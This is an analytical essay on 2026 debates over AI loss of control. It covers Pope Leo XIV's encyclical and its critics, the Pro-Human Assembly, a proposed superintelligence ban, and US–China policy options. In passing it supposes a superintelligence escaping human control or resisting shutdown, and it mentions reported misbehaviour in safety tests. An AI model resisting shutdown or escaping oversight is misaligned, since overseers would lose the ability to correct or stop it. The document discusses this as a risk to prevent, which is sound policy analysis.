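Leo's best-known phrase is in paragraph 110, where he says that regulating AI is not enough and that we must "disarm" it. He means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, which he sees in business as well as among armies. This is close to Aguirre's complaint about the race to AGI, and a treaty to end that race would satisfy both men. Disarming, Leo writes, "does not mean renouncing technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity". In context, "dominating humanity" more naturally means a society leaving its choices to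 technical power or to the owners of that power, though it also sounds like loss of control.

### The "anti-human vision" and human limits

In paragraph 112, Leo warns of an "anti-human vision". He means what popes call the technocratic paradigm, the habit of judging everything by efficiency, control and profit. A hospital manager who thought of patients only as costs would hold this vision even if they never used a computer. Leo is criticising values that almost anyone can come to hold, whereas Bannon had used similar language about particular men in Silicon Valley.

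In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo describes transhumanism as a wish to enhance human beings and posthumanism as a wish to combine them with machines, and says that both "interpret progress as surpassing the human condition". One of his objections, which doesn't depend on religion, is that if we come to see people as things to improve, we may begin to value the improved ones more than the rest. Hawley had made a cruder version of this point when he predicted that genetically modified people would rule over everyone else.

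Leo's other objection is that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them", because weakness and illness give us occasions for compassion and wisdom. He agrees that relieving suffering is wise. Mowshowitz was appalled, and compared the passage to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps anyone with unusual ability. He also found it odd for a pope to praise finitude while promising eternal life. Leo's answer to the second point is that people can become "more than human" only through God, which will persuade few people who don't share his faith. On the first point, he never says how much relief of suffering is too much, and a drug that slowed ageing would be a hard case for him.

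Leo writes in paragraph 126 that humanity is never to be "replaced or surpassed". The preceding paragraphs praise the founders of the Red Cross and the United Nations, and unknown people who behaved heroically. Leo wants their example to guide technical progress. "Replaced" fits successionism and "surpassed" fits transhumanism, but Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal department, did not distinguish between the two at the encyclical's launch. He said these philosophies claim "that humanity has reached its expiration date and must simply be replaced".

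Leo's principle would condemn a company that set out to replace humanity, but it is much less useful against one that did so by accident. The company's engineers could agree with all of paragraph 126 and still build something they could not stop.

### Work and weapons in the later chapters

The fourth chapter is about truth, education, work and new forms of slavery. Leo thinks that people need work for their dignity and that state payments are no substitute. He accepts the automation of menial tasks but wants governments and companies to protect employment. He also warns about children having smartphones and about platforms designed to be addictive. All these harms can occur even if AI obeys its owners perfectly.

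The fifth chapter, on war, comes closer to discussing loss of control. Leo observes that autonomous weapons are less and less subject to human direction. He says we may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, and asks that an identifiable person be responsible for every potentially lethal decision. He also says investigators must be able to reconstruct how a military system reached its decision, and calls for an international agreement to curb the technological arms race.

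Mowshowitz considers the rule on lethal decisions the most practical request in the encyclical. A general could put it into an order. The rule goes well beyond the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which bars AI from controlling weapons of mass destruction but not other weapons. The word "irreversible" might even cover letting AI systems design their successors, though Leo uses it in a discussion of war.

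The rule limits what commanders may delegate, but it does not protect against a system that makes a decision nobody delegated to it. In the encyclical, Leo does not discuss such a system or mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

### Three critics

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the safety advocate Häggström praises paragraphs 98 and 107 of the encyclical and hopes that the Church will join an alliance against reckless AI companies. He has reservations about Leo's economics but would gladly overlook them for that alliance. But he finds it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging text doesn't mention the danger that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The omission suggests to readers that the danger is too remote to take seriously.

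He blames paragraph 99. He argues that people who think AI only imitates intelligence can easily assume it could never challenge us. He particularly dislikes the description of machine learning as "statistical adaptation", because it suggests that a system made of simple parts can't be intelligent, even though human brains are made of atoms. He grants that Leo can answer this objection better than secular sceptics can, since Leo believes people also have souls.

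Mowshowitz similarly complains that Leo rules out AI minds almost without argument and so never has to ask what happens when AI is much smarter than we are. He quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who wanted the Church to consider what people should do "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet" and wasn't asking it to grant AI a soul.

Their explanation is plausible but can't be complete. *Antiqua et Nova* took much the same view of machine intelligence, yet it discussed AGI and superintelligence in a paragraph. Paragraph 99 also does not lessen the danger, since a system can resist being switched off without having an inner life, and the speed and computational capacity that Leo concedes would make it hard to stop.

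Shakeel Hashim, the third critic, makes the comparison with *Antiqua et Nova* himself in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026). He also recalls that Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI, had warned against letting superintelligence proceed "without sufficient oversight". Hashim thinks much of the encyclical reads like a 2022 paper on AI ethics because it discusses biased algorithms, water use and control of data. A commenter on the article asked whether the head of an AI laboratory would rather receive this encyclical or one insisting on independent evaluation before any frontier model is released.

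A week earlier, in the Humans First letter signed by 60 people, Bannon's allies had asked Trump for almost the same measure this reader wanted from the Pope.

Two of the three critics disagree about the call in paragraph 107 for politics that can slow things down. Häggström welcomes it, but Mowshowitz expects committees of "communities" to obstruct useful products and leave the dangerous research alone. That is a real risk if governments act on Leo's words as written, since he asks for slower adoption and says little about frontier research.

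Most journalists did not mention that the encyclical leaves out superintelligence. In Mowshowitz's survey of the coverage, the Financial Times led with the "idolatry of profit", The Atlantic emphasised unemployment, and CNN focused on war and the concentration of power. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning about an anti-human vision. A Catholic who followed the story in any of these outlets would have learned a good deal about the Pope's view of AI companies but nothing about AI that people cannot control.

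### What a defender of the encyclical can answer

Some readers think Leo was right to leave the subject out. A column in UnHerd (2026) uses the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for dire warnings that serve as advertising. An executive who warns that his product may enslave the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, argues that countering the "secular apocalypses" of AI culture is a central theme of the encyclical, which would make the omission deliberate.

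The point about advertising is fair, but a warning can be true even if someone profits from it, and many of the people who give this one have nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, who has spent years warning about loss of control, praised Leo for speaking up.

A better defence starts from the fact that the encyclical is a work of Catholic social teaching, written for a time that AI is shaping. Carlo Martinucci, a Roman Catholic whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads it this way. He puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10% but still thinks the critics expected the wrong thing, and he asks people not to overlook paragraph 98 in their annoyance at paragraph 99. The pope also admits that his statements about AI may quickly become outdated, which leaves him or his successors free to say more. And he asks for independent oversight, a named person responsible for irreversible decisions and an agreement to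 curb the arms race, all of which would reduce the danger from superintelligence whatever his reasons for requesting them.

The defence can add that Leo accepts useful technology. He credits AI with "tangible benefits across many fields" and says that disarming it doesn't mean giving it up. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) discusses whether he opposes centralised power rather than technology, and the encyclical largely supports that reading. This makes him a better partner for safety advocates than Hawley, who wanted to keep driverless trucks off the road however safe they were.

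Some of Leo's fellow critics of AI were disappointed by this. The blog post *Eh?* (2026) quotes Matthew Walther's complaint in the New York Times that the Pope should be "going to war" against AI. Walther thought it fair to question the presence of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who helped present the encyclical. He asked readers to imagine Leo XIII inviting John D. Rockefeller to a speech on the dignity of labour. At the presentation, Olah said that commercial and geopolitical pressures can conflict with doing the right thing, and politely hinted that paragraph 99 was mistaken. Häggström adds, based on two analyses of the encyclical, that AI, probably Anthropic's Claude, very likely wrote large parts of it. Even if those analyses are correct, they can't show who decided what the encyclical would teach.

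The defence does not fully answer Hashim. The 83-page text discusses smartphones and data-centre water, so it could have included a paragraph on superintelligence, and the Vatican had already written one. The omission also matters in practice. Leo gives governments reasons to slow AI until it is fair, accountable and open to public debate, but a superintelligence could in principle meet all those conditions at launch and be beyond anyone's control a month later.

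### The two texts under the five questions

| Question | Humans First letter | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
|---|---|---|
| Do they name AI escaping control? | No, in the passages that the press reported | No, apart from weapons that are less and less under human direction |
| Do they single out superintelligence or highly autonomous systems? | No, they single out dangerous frontier models | Only autonomous weapons |
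| Do they ask for a measure that would reduce the danger? | Yes, government approval, although it comes after internal use | In part, through oversight and an agreement to curb the arms race |
| Do they accept AI that people can control? | Yes, once the government has approved it | Yes, as a valuable tool |
| Do they object to enhancement or automation as such? | Not in the reported passages | To enhancement, yes; to automation, only where it costs people decent work |

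By this test, neither text refers to loss of control. The letter proposes an approval requirement, a power that safety advocates badly want governments to have, but its reasons for the requirement would lead examiners to focus on criminals and foreign enemies. If a later president found that the models no longer helped anyone make a weapon, those reasons would no longer apply and the requirement might be dropped.

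Leo's reasons would last longer, because he thinks every person has a dignity that does not depend on ability. He would therefore have grounds to resist humanity's replacement even by something wiser and kinder than we are. But he doesn't explain how this could happen against everybody's wishes. A Catholic senator who agreed with both texts could vote to screen AI models for bioweapons and to require a human decision before any weapon is fired, yet never think to ask a company whether it could switch off its own model.

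## The Pro-Human Assembly and the contest over the word, September to December 2026

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a one-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington to build on the March declaration. The institute says more than 650 leaders and advocates came. The New York Times counted several hundred, according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*. Unlike the New Orleans meeting, where participants could not reveal who had said what, the assembly had a public speakers' list and politicians who wanted journalists to quote them.

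The weekend before the assembly, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development to keep the technology under human control, as NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported. Axios connected their appeal with a series of alarming cybersecurity breaches that used AI. The institute was campaigning against both companies and had kept the industry out of New Orleans, but their appeal matched part of what it wanted.

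Donald Trump said the companies were exaggerating. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported some guardrails but thought the companies should police safety themselves. He told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States.

Meanwhile, Johnson's House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, possibly on the day of the assembly. The bill was meant to shield Americans from higher energy costs caused by data centres. Many voters were angry about those costs, but the bill had nothing to do with controlling AI.

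### What the speakers feared and what they wanted

The table gives the positions of six speakers. The words of Weingarten and Garcia, and Bannon's remark about guardrails, come from Axios' preview of the event. The rest of Bannon's position and those of Sanders and Casar come from reports of the day by Stan and by Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. The last column gives a judgement about each request, regardless of the speaker's reasons for making it.

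| Speaker | Danger | Request | Would it reduce the danger of losing control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | The loss of tens of millions of jobs, and a race "towards a cliff" | A treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Yes, if both countries comply |
| Greg Casar, Democratic congressman | None in the remark Curi quotes | A law banning superintelligence | Yes, within the United States |
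| Steve Bannon, former Trump adviser | "Oligarchs" who lied about "acceleration with zero guardrails", and the Chinese Communist Party | No American AI technology for China, and executive action to slow AI | Partly, depending on the executive action |
| Jacob Coxon, former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher | Unsafe development, which led him to leave Anthropic | AI under human control | Yes, but this is an aim without a method |
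| Randi Weingarten, teachers' union president | Politicians who value innovation above safety | Equal weight for safety, and agreements with companies on AI in schools | Hardly, since the agreement she praised is about pupils' data |
| Megan Garcia, mother of a boy who died after talking to a chatbot | Harm to children from chatbots and social media | Protection for children from both | No |

Three others on the programme came from the right or the churches. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals had signed both the October Statement and the declaration, so he had already endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence. The third was Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Curi's report of the day quotes only Sanders, Bannon and Casar, so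 readers who relied on it learned nothing about the religious case.

Coxon had worked on AI at two of the leading companies, so he was probably the speaker best placed to describe loss of control from experience. Five days earlier, NPR had covered a warning about AI "going rogue" from a former Anthropic researcher, presumably Coxon. He was also valuable to the organisers because, unlike a senator or a bishop, he had given up a job in the industry because of its dangers.

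Sanders was less clear about what the cliff represented. He had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February and convened a Senate briefing on AI dangers the week before the assembly, so he knew the argument about superintelligence well. But in the passage that Reuters reported, he spoke about professions disappearing and young people struggling to find work. Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una "Asamblea Pro-Humanos"* (2026) printed another passage in Spanish, in which he complained that the public had had almost no say in the AI revolution, despite supposedly living in a democracy.

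These are two different objections, and neither depends on AI escaping control. A government could meet the second, democratic objection by holding a referendum, but the danger would remain if voters approved superintelligence.

Sanders's new proposal was nevertheless much more specific than his spring proposal to halt data centres, because he now wanted to stop a particular kind of AI. Safety advocates may have persuaded him to change his remedy, while he continued to give the reasons his supporters already cared about. That would be a good but fragile result for the advocates. If economists later concluded that AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed, his stated case for the ban would be weaker, even though the systems would be just as hard to control.

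Garcia's remarks show how one member's priority can compete with another's. She told Axios that she would not accept a "bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. From her point of view, refusing that trade is generous. But Congress can put both subjects in one bill, and other parents might accept the trade. Safety advocates would then have to publicly oppose a child-safety bill, alongside some of the families who had spoken at their own event.

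According to Axios, some speakers also hoped to turn worries about jobs, living costs, mental health and children into votes in the November midterms. Another speaker, the New York legislator Alex Bores, had lost a congressional primary in June that centred on AI safety. His loss gave candidates a reason to talk about voters' everyday concerns instead, though one defeat doesn't prove that AI safety loses votes.

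### Two answers to the fear of China

Sanders and Bannon agreed that technology companies had too much power but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit the following week. Bannon wanted the government to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, before turning to regulation at home. He said this would mean "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

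Sanders and Bannon were both answering Johnson's objection that if America slows down, China will win. Sanders's treaty would require China to slow down too. Bannon's quarantine might leave China unable to keep up, which would let America slow down without falling behind.

**The treaty** would remove the main reason for racing, provided that each country could tell whether the other was cheating. Sanders's two aims, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, support each other here. Suppose inspectors need six months to discover a secret project. If both countries had paused at a level from which superintelligence was still two years away, there would be about eighteen months to respond. If the treaty banned only superintelligence, both might carry on until they were three months away from it, and the inspectors would arrive too late. (The figures are invented, but the point holds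 for any figures in which the last step is quicker than the inspection.)

The quarantine would slow only Chinese developers. If the best of them are nine months behind and losing American chips doubles that gap, American companies could stop for up to eighteen months without being overtaken. That would answer Johnson, but only for a limited time, and only if a rule made the companies stop. Without one, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would keep racing each other even if Chinese laboratories ran short of chips.

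| Policy | What happens to the race | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a pause and reliable inspection | Both countries stop well short of superintelligence | Either government withdraws |
| Treaty that bans only superintelligence | Both continue to the edge of it | A secret project finishes before inspectors find it |
| Quarantine with a pause in the United States | China falls behind and American companies stop | China catches up before researchers learn how to control superintelligence |
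| Quarantine alone | China falls behind and American companies continue | An American company loses control of what it builds |

Bannon wants both the quarantine and a slowdown in AI development. He told the assembly that Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down, and that "this is going to have to be executive action". His full programme therefore resembles the third row. But the quarantine comes first, and Trump, who wants to stay ahead of China, has every reason to adopt it and ignore the slowdown. The country would then end up in the fourth row.

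The part of the quarantine meant to stop the theft of American technology would help even someone who cared only about loss of control. Bannon wants to stop this theft, and Paul Christiano also wants better protection against it. A stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards and don't intend to switch it off. Better security would also let an American company pause without worrying that someone would steal its latest work and continue it.

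Hostility over trade does not rule out an agreement on weapons. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to it. The threat of losing chips might even persuade China to negotiate. A complete cut-off would be less useful, because the United States would have nothing left to withhold. It would also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which American companies could not fit with the location checks and licences that Aguirre hopes to use for enforcement.

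The disagreement depends in large part on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If its owner could, the first country to build one might dominate the rest, and Bannon would have good reason to keep it from the Chinese Communist Party almost regardless of the consequences. If nobody could, as Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion*, a Chinese superintelligence would threaten the Party as well as the United States. China would then have a selfish reason to sign Sanders's treaty, and America would gain nothing by building one first. The coalition's shared demand that humans stay in charge leaves this question open, and Bannon can agree with it while taking "humans" to mean Americans.

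Sanders and Bannon both need Trump to act, because only the president can negotiate the treaty or take the executive action. In the same speech, Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", which may have been fair but seems unlikely to win his help. Bannon has more influence with Trump, although he did not get the mandatory approval of frontier models that he asked for in May.

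At the United Nations in late September, world leaders called for AI development to be better paced and coordinated, and a group of heads of state issued a joint statement titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls at the UN but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In early September, Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill with the same aims as the proposed treaty. Stan describes these aims as pausing the development of advanced AI and banning superintelligence. On the day of the assembly, Sanders said he would introduce the bill the following week. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Casar said that Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam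 on serious AI protections".

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit something nobody has yet announced and leave today's products on sale, whereas a pause on advanced AI would affect companies immediately. The scope of the pause depends on how "advanced" is defined. A threshold just above the strongest existing models would stop only the next generation, while a lower one could stop a hospital supplier from training an ordinary diagnostic system.

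The ban needs a threshold as well. The October Statement's preamble defines superintelligence by what it can do, and examiners can test that only after a developer has built the system. By then the system might already be resisting control. An enforceable law would therefore have to restrict something officials can measure beforehand. It could limit computation, as Aguirre's cap does, or certain kinds of research, such as letting AI systems design their successors.

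In December the bill's prospects were poor in the short term but better after that. If both chambers have not passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again. The new Congress will be more sympathetic. The morning after the Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. He thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

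Even those numbers would not be enough to ban superintelligence over Trump's objection. It normally takes 60 senators to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Ratifying a treaty also takes two-thirds of the Senate. So the sponsors would need at least four Republican senators to bring the bill to a vote and eleven to override a veto, assuming every Democrat supported them.

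The alliance with the right could matter most here. Blackburn and Bannon helped block a law in 2025, and the sponsors now need people like them to pass one. But both sponsors come from the left, and Bannon told the assembly he preferred executive action. A president can issue an order faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can cancel it just as fast, which is a serious drawback for a prohibition that may have to last decades.

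### Companies that call themselves humanist

By the autumn, people in and around the AI industry were also calling it humanist or pro-human. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" is the boldest example, because the declaration would prohibit superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the project, is nevertheless on the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories.

The clause Suleyman signed leaves scientists and the public to judge whether people can control an AI. He could say in his defence that he intends to build only AI that people can control, but Microsoft could sincerely believe it had solved that problem and still be in breach. "Humanist" describes what the company wants its system to do, and safety advocates doubt that developers can reliably build systems that do what they want.

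Microsoft has earned some goodwill from the coalition in a more modest way. Weingarten told Axios about its agreement with teachers' unions, the first of its kind, which keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology. She presented it as the sort of solution people find when Congress does nothing. The agreement is useful, and it also shows that a company can meet one ally's standard while working on what another ally wants to ban, even though both allies can call their standards "pro-human".

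Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, defended the industry more broadly. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, published in October, Camosy (2026) conceded that transhumanism had "a foothold" in Silicon Valley but argued that many people at the AI laboratories shared the Church's pro-human vision. He is probably right, since even on Critch's informal figures, only a small minority of AI professionals would welcome or accept human extinction. His point usefully corrects Toscano, who had accused Silicon Valley as a whole of trying to supplant the human person.

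Camosy's case should not reassure anyone about loss of control, since a devout Catholic engineer can still train a system that learns the wrong goal. But it is useful in practice, because employees who share the coalition's values may be willing to warn the public, as Coxon did, or to press their employers from inside. The institute's August newsletter reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. Campaigners who call the whole industry "anti-human" risk insulting these employees.

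### Should sceptics believe the companies' warnings?

The companies' appeal for a slowdown was awkward for religious and populist critics who had spent years telling people not to trust the companies. Bannon treated the appeal as a confession, saying the oligarchs had been "forced to admit they've lied from the beginning", which let him accept their warning without thinking better of them.

Russell Moore, an evangelical writer at Christianity Today (not the Johnnie Moore who organised the letter to Trump), made a similar argument less angrily in Moore (2026), *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. According to the article's summary, the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are "almost beyond human control", and he asked why no one cared.

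This refers to loss of control much more plainly than anything quoted from Sanders or Bannon at the assembly. Moore also separates whether the executives are good people from whether their machines are dangerous, two questions that the word "anti-human" conflates. A cigarette company that admitted its product caused cancer would deserve to be believed, at least on that point.

Catholic experts reached much the same conclusion. In *Experts*, Christian (2026) reported for the Catholic news agency OSV News that two AI specialists thought the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding, and that the Church was already helping to shape the discussion. The encyclical four months earlier had left out superintelligence, but Catholics were now at least discussing the pace of development as well as the pace of adoption.

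Nathalie Maréchal, who writes about technology policy, rejected the companies' premise that superintelligence is near. Her *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) describes this belief as Silicon Valley hype with a cult behind it. She first argues that a major part of SpaceX's pitch for its June share sale, which briefly made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, was the claim that such AI is almost here. Investors who believe this will pay more for the shares, and governments that believe it may decide they can only adapt.

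She then says the cult's members believe that these machines may deserve the same moral standing as people, that humans will upload their minds and merge with the machines, and that the resulting posthumans will succeed our species. In her view, the members dream of "a world where people are superfluous", ruled by a few rich men. She places them within what the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven related movements including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism.

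Like Bannon and Hawley, Maréchal accuses technology leaders of wanting to make ordinary people unnecessary, although she writes from concern for human rights and democracy. But her bundle also includes many of the people who first warned about superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky, a leading figure in rationalism. She would therefore put some of the coalition's founders on the "anti-human" side.

Her evidence about motives is better than her case against the danger. She defines the hoped-for superintelligence as a "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" being, which makes it easy to dismiss. The October Statement's definition requires none of these qualities. Musk's beliefs about consciousness also have no bearing on the misbehaviour in safety tests that the *Singapore Consensus* had reported in July.

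Maréchal does identify a real risk in the companies' warnings. If officials believe that only the people who build superintelligence understand it, they may let those people write the rules. Johnson already wanted companies to police themselves. A reader can share Maréchal's distrust and still follow Moore's advice by taking the companies' warnings seriously while looking to somebody else for policy.

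### After the elections

On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy said that "the pro-human movement is winning". Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement* that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI, and had rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley and failed to show their "pro-human credentials".

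He said that AI companies were selling companions for children, selling replacements for workers, and forcing data centres on communities that did not want them. He contrasted this with AI tools that improve people's lives, and said that voters wanted strong guardrails. He did not mention superintelligence or the possibility that people might be unable to correct or stop an AI system, so by the test this reference uses, the statement does not refer to loss of control. A candidate could address all three complaints and still let a company build a superintelligence, provided the community hosting the data centre wanted it.

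Kleinman's claim of victory is partly right. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states, went against the industry. Candidates also had reason to fear the campaign groups, because Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*).

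The effect on Congress is harder to judge. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, that figure includes voters who objected to a nearby data centre as well as those who feared extinction. More voters named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks thought AI's influence on the congressional results was unclear. Hashim wrote that this was not "the AI election", except in certain local races and ballot measures. In such a one-sided year, some of the candidates the campaign groups opposed would probably have lost anyway.

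Gage found that political committees representing AI safety and AI populism had spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from the committees of what she calls the Tech Right, so the victory was also not simply one of voters over money. The assembly's complaint about rich men buying elections still has some force, since a handful of donors supplied much of the industry's money.

The vote on data centres may still slow AI development. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs had warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. But companies could get round local moratoria in much the same ways as they could a national halt.

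Gage sorts the people in this fight into six factions, including AI Safety, AI Populists and MAGA Populists. She complains that the usual labels for campaign groups, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", hide the differences among those who use them. "Pro-human" hides even more, because it covers people from at least three of her factions, as well as Suleyman, an executive at one of the largest technology companies, who signed the declaration.

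The institute kept talking about loss of control. In June it had warned of "a runaway to superintelligence", and its August newsletter reported what it called a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI. On 28 September it called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. It returned to the subject on 18 November in a piece condemning Anthropic, linked from the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*.

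In these few examples, the institute is specific when it addresses companies, governments and its own subscribers, and general when it talks about voters. Only the general message has "pro-human" in its headline. The phrase had therefore become less specific by the end of 2026, at least in electoral politics. In March the institute had attached the phrase to 33 principles, including a prohibition on superintelligence. In November the institute used it for popular complaints about AI companies, while Sanders and Casar were asking Congress for that prohibition.
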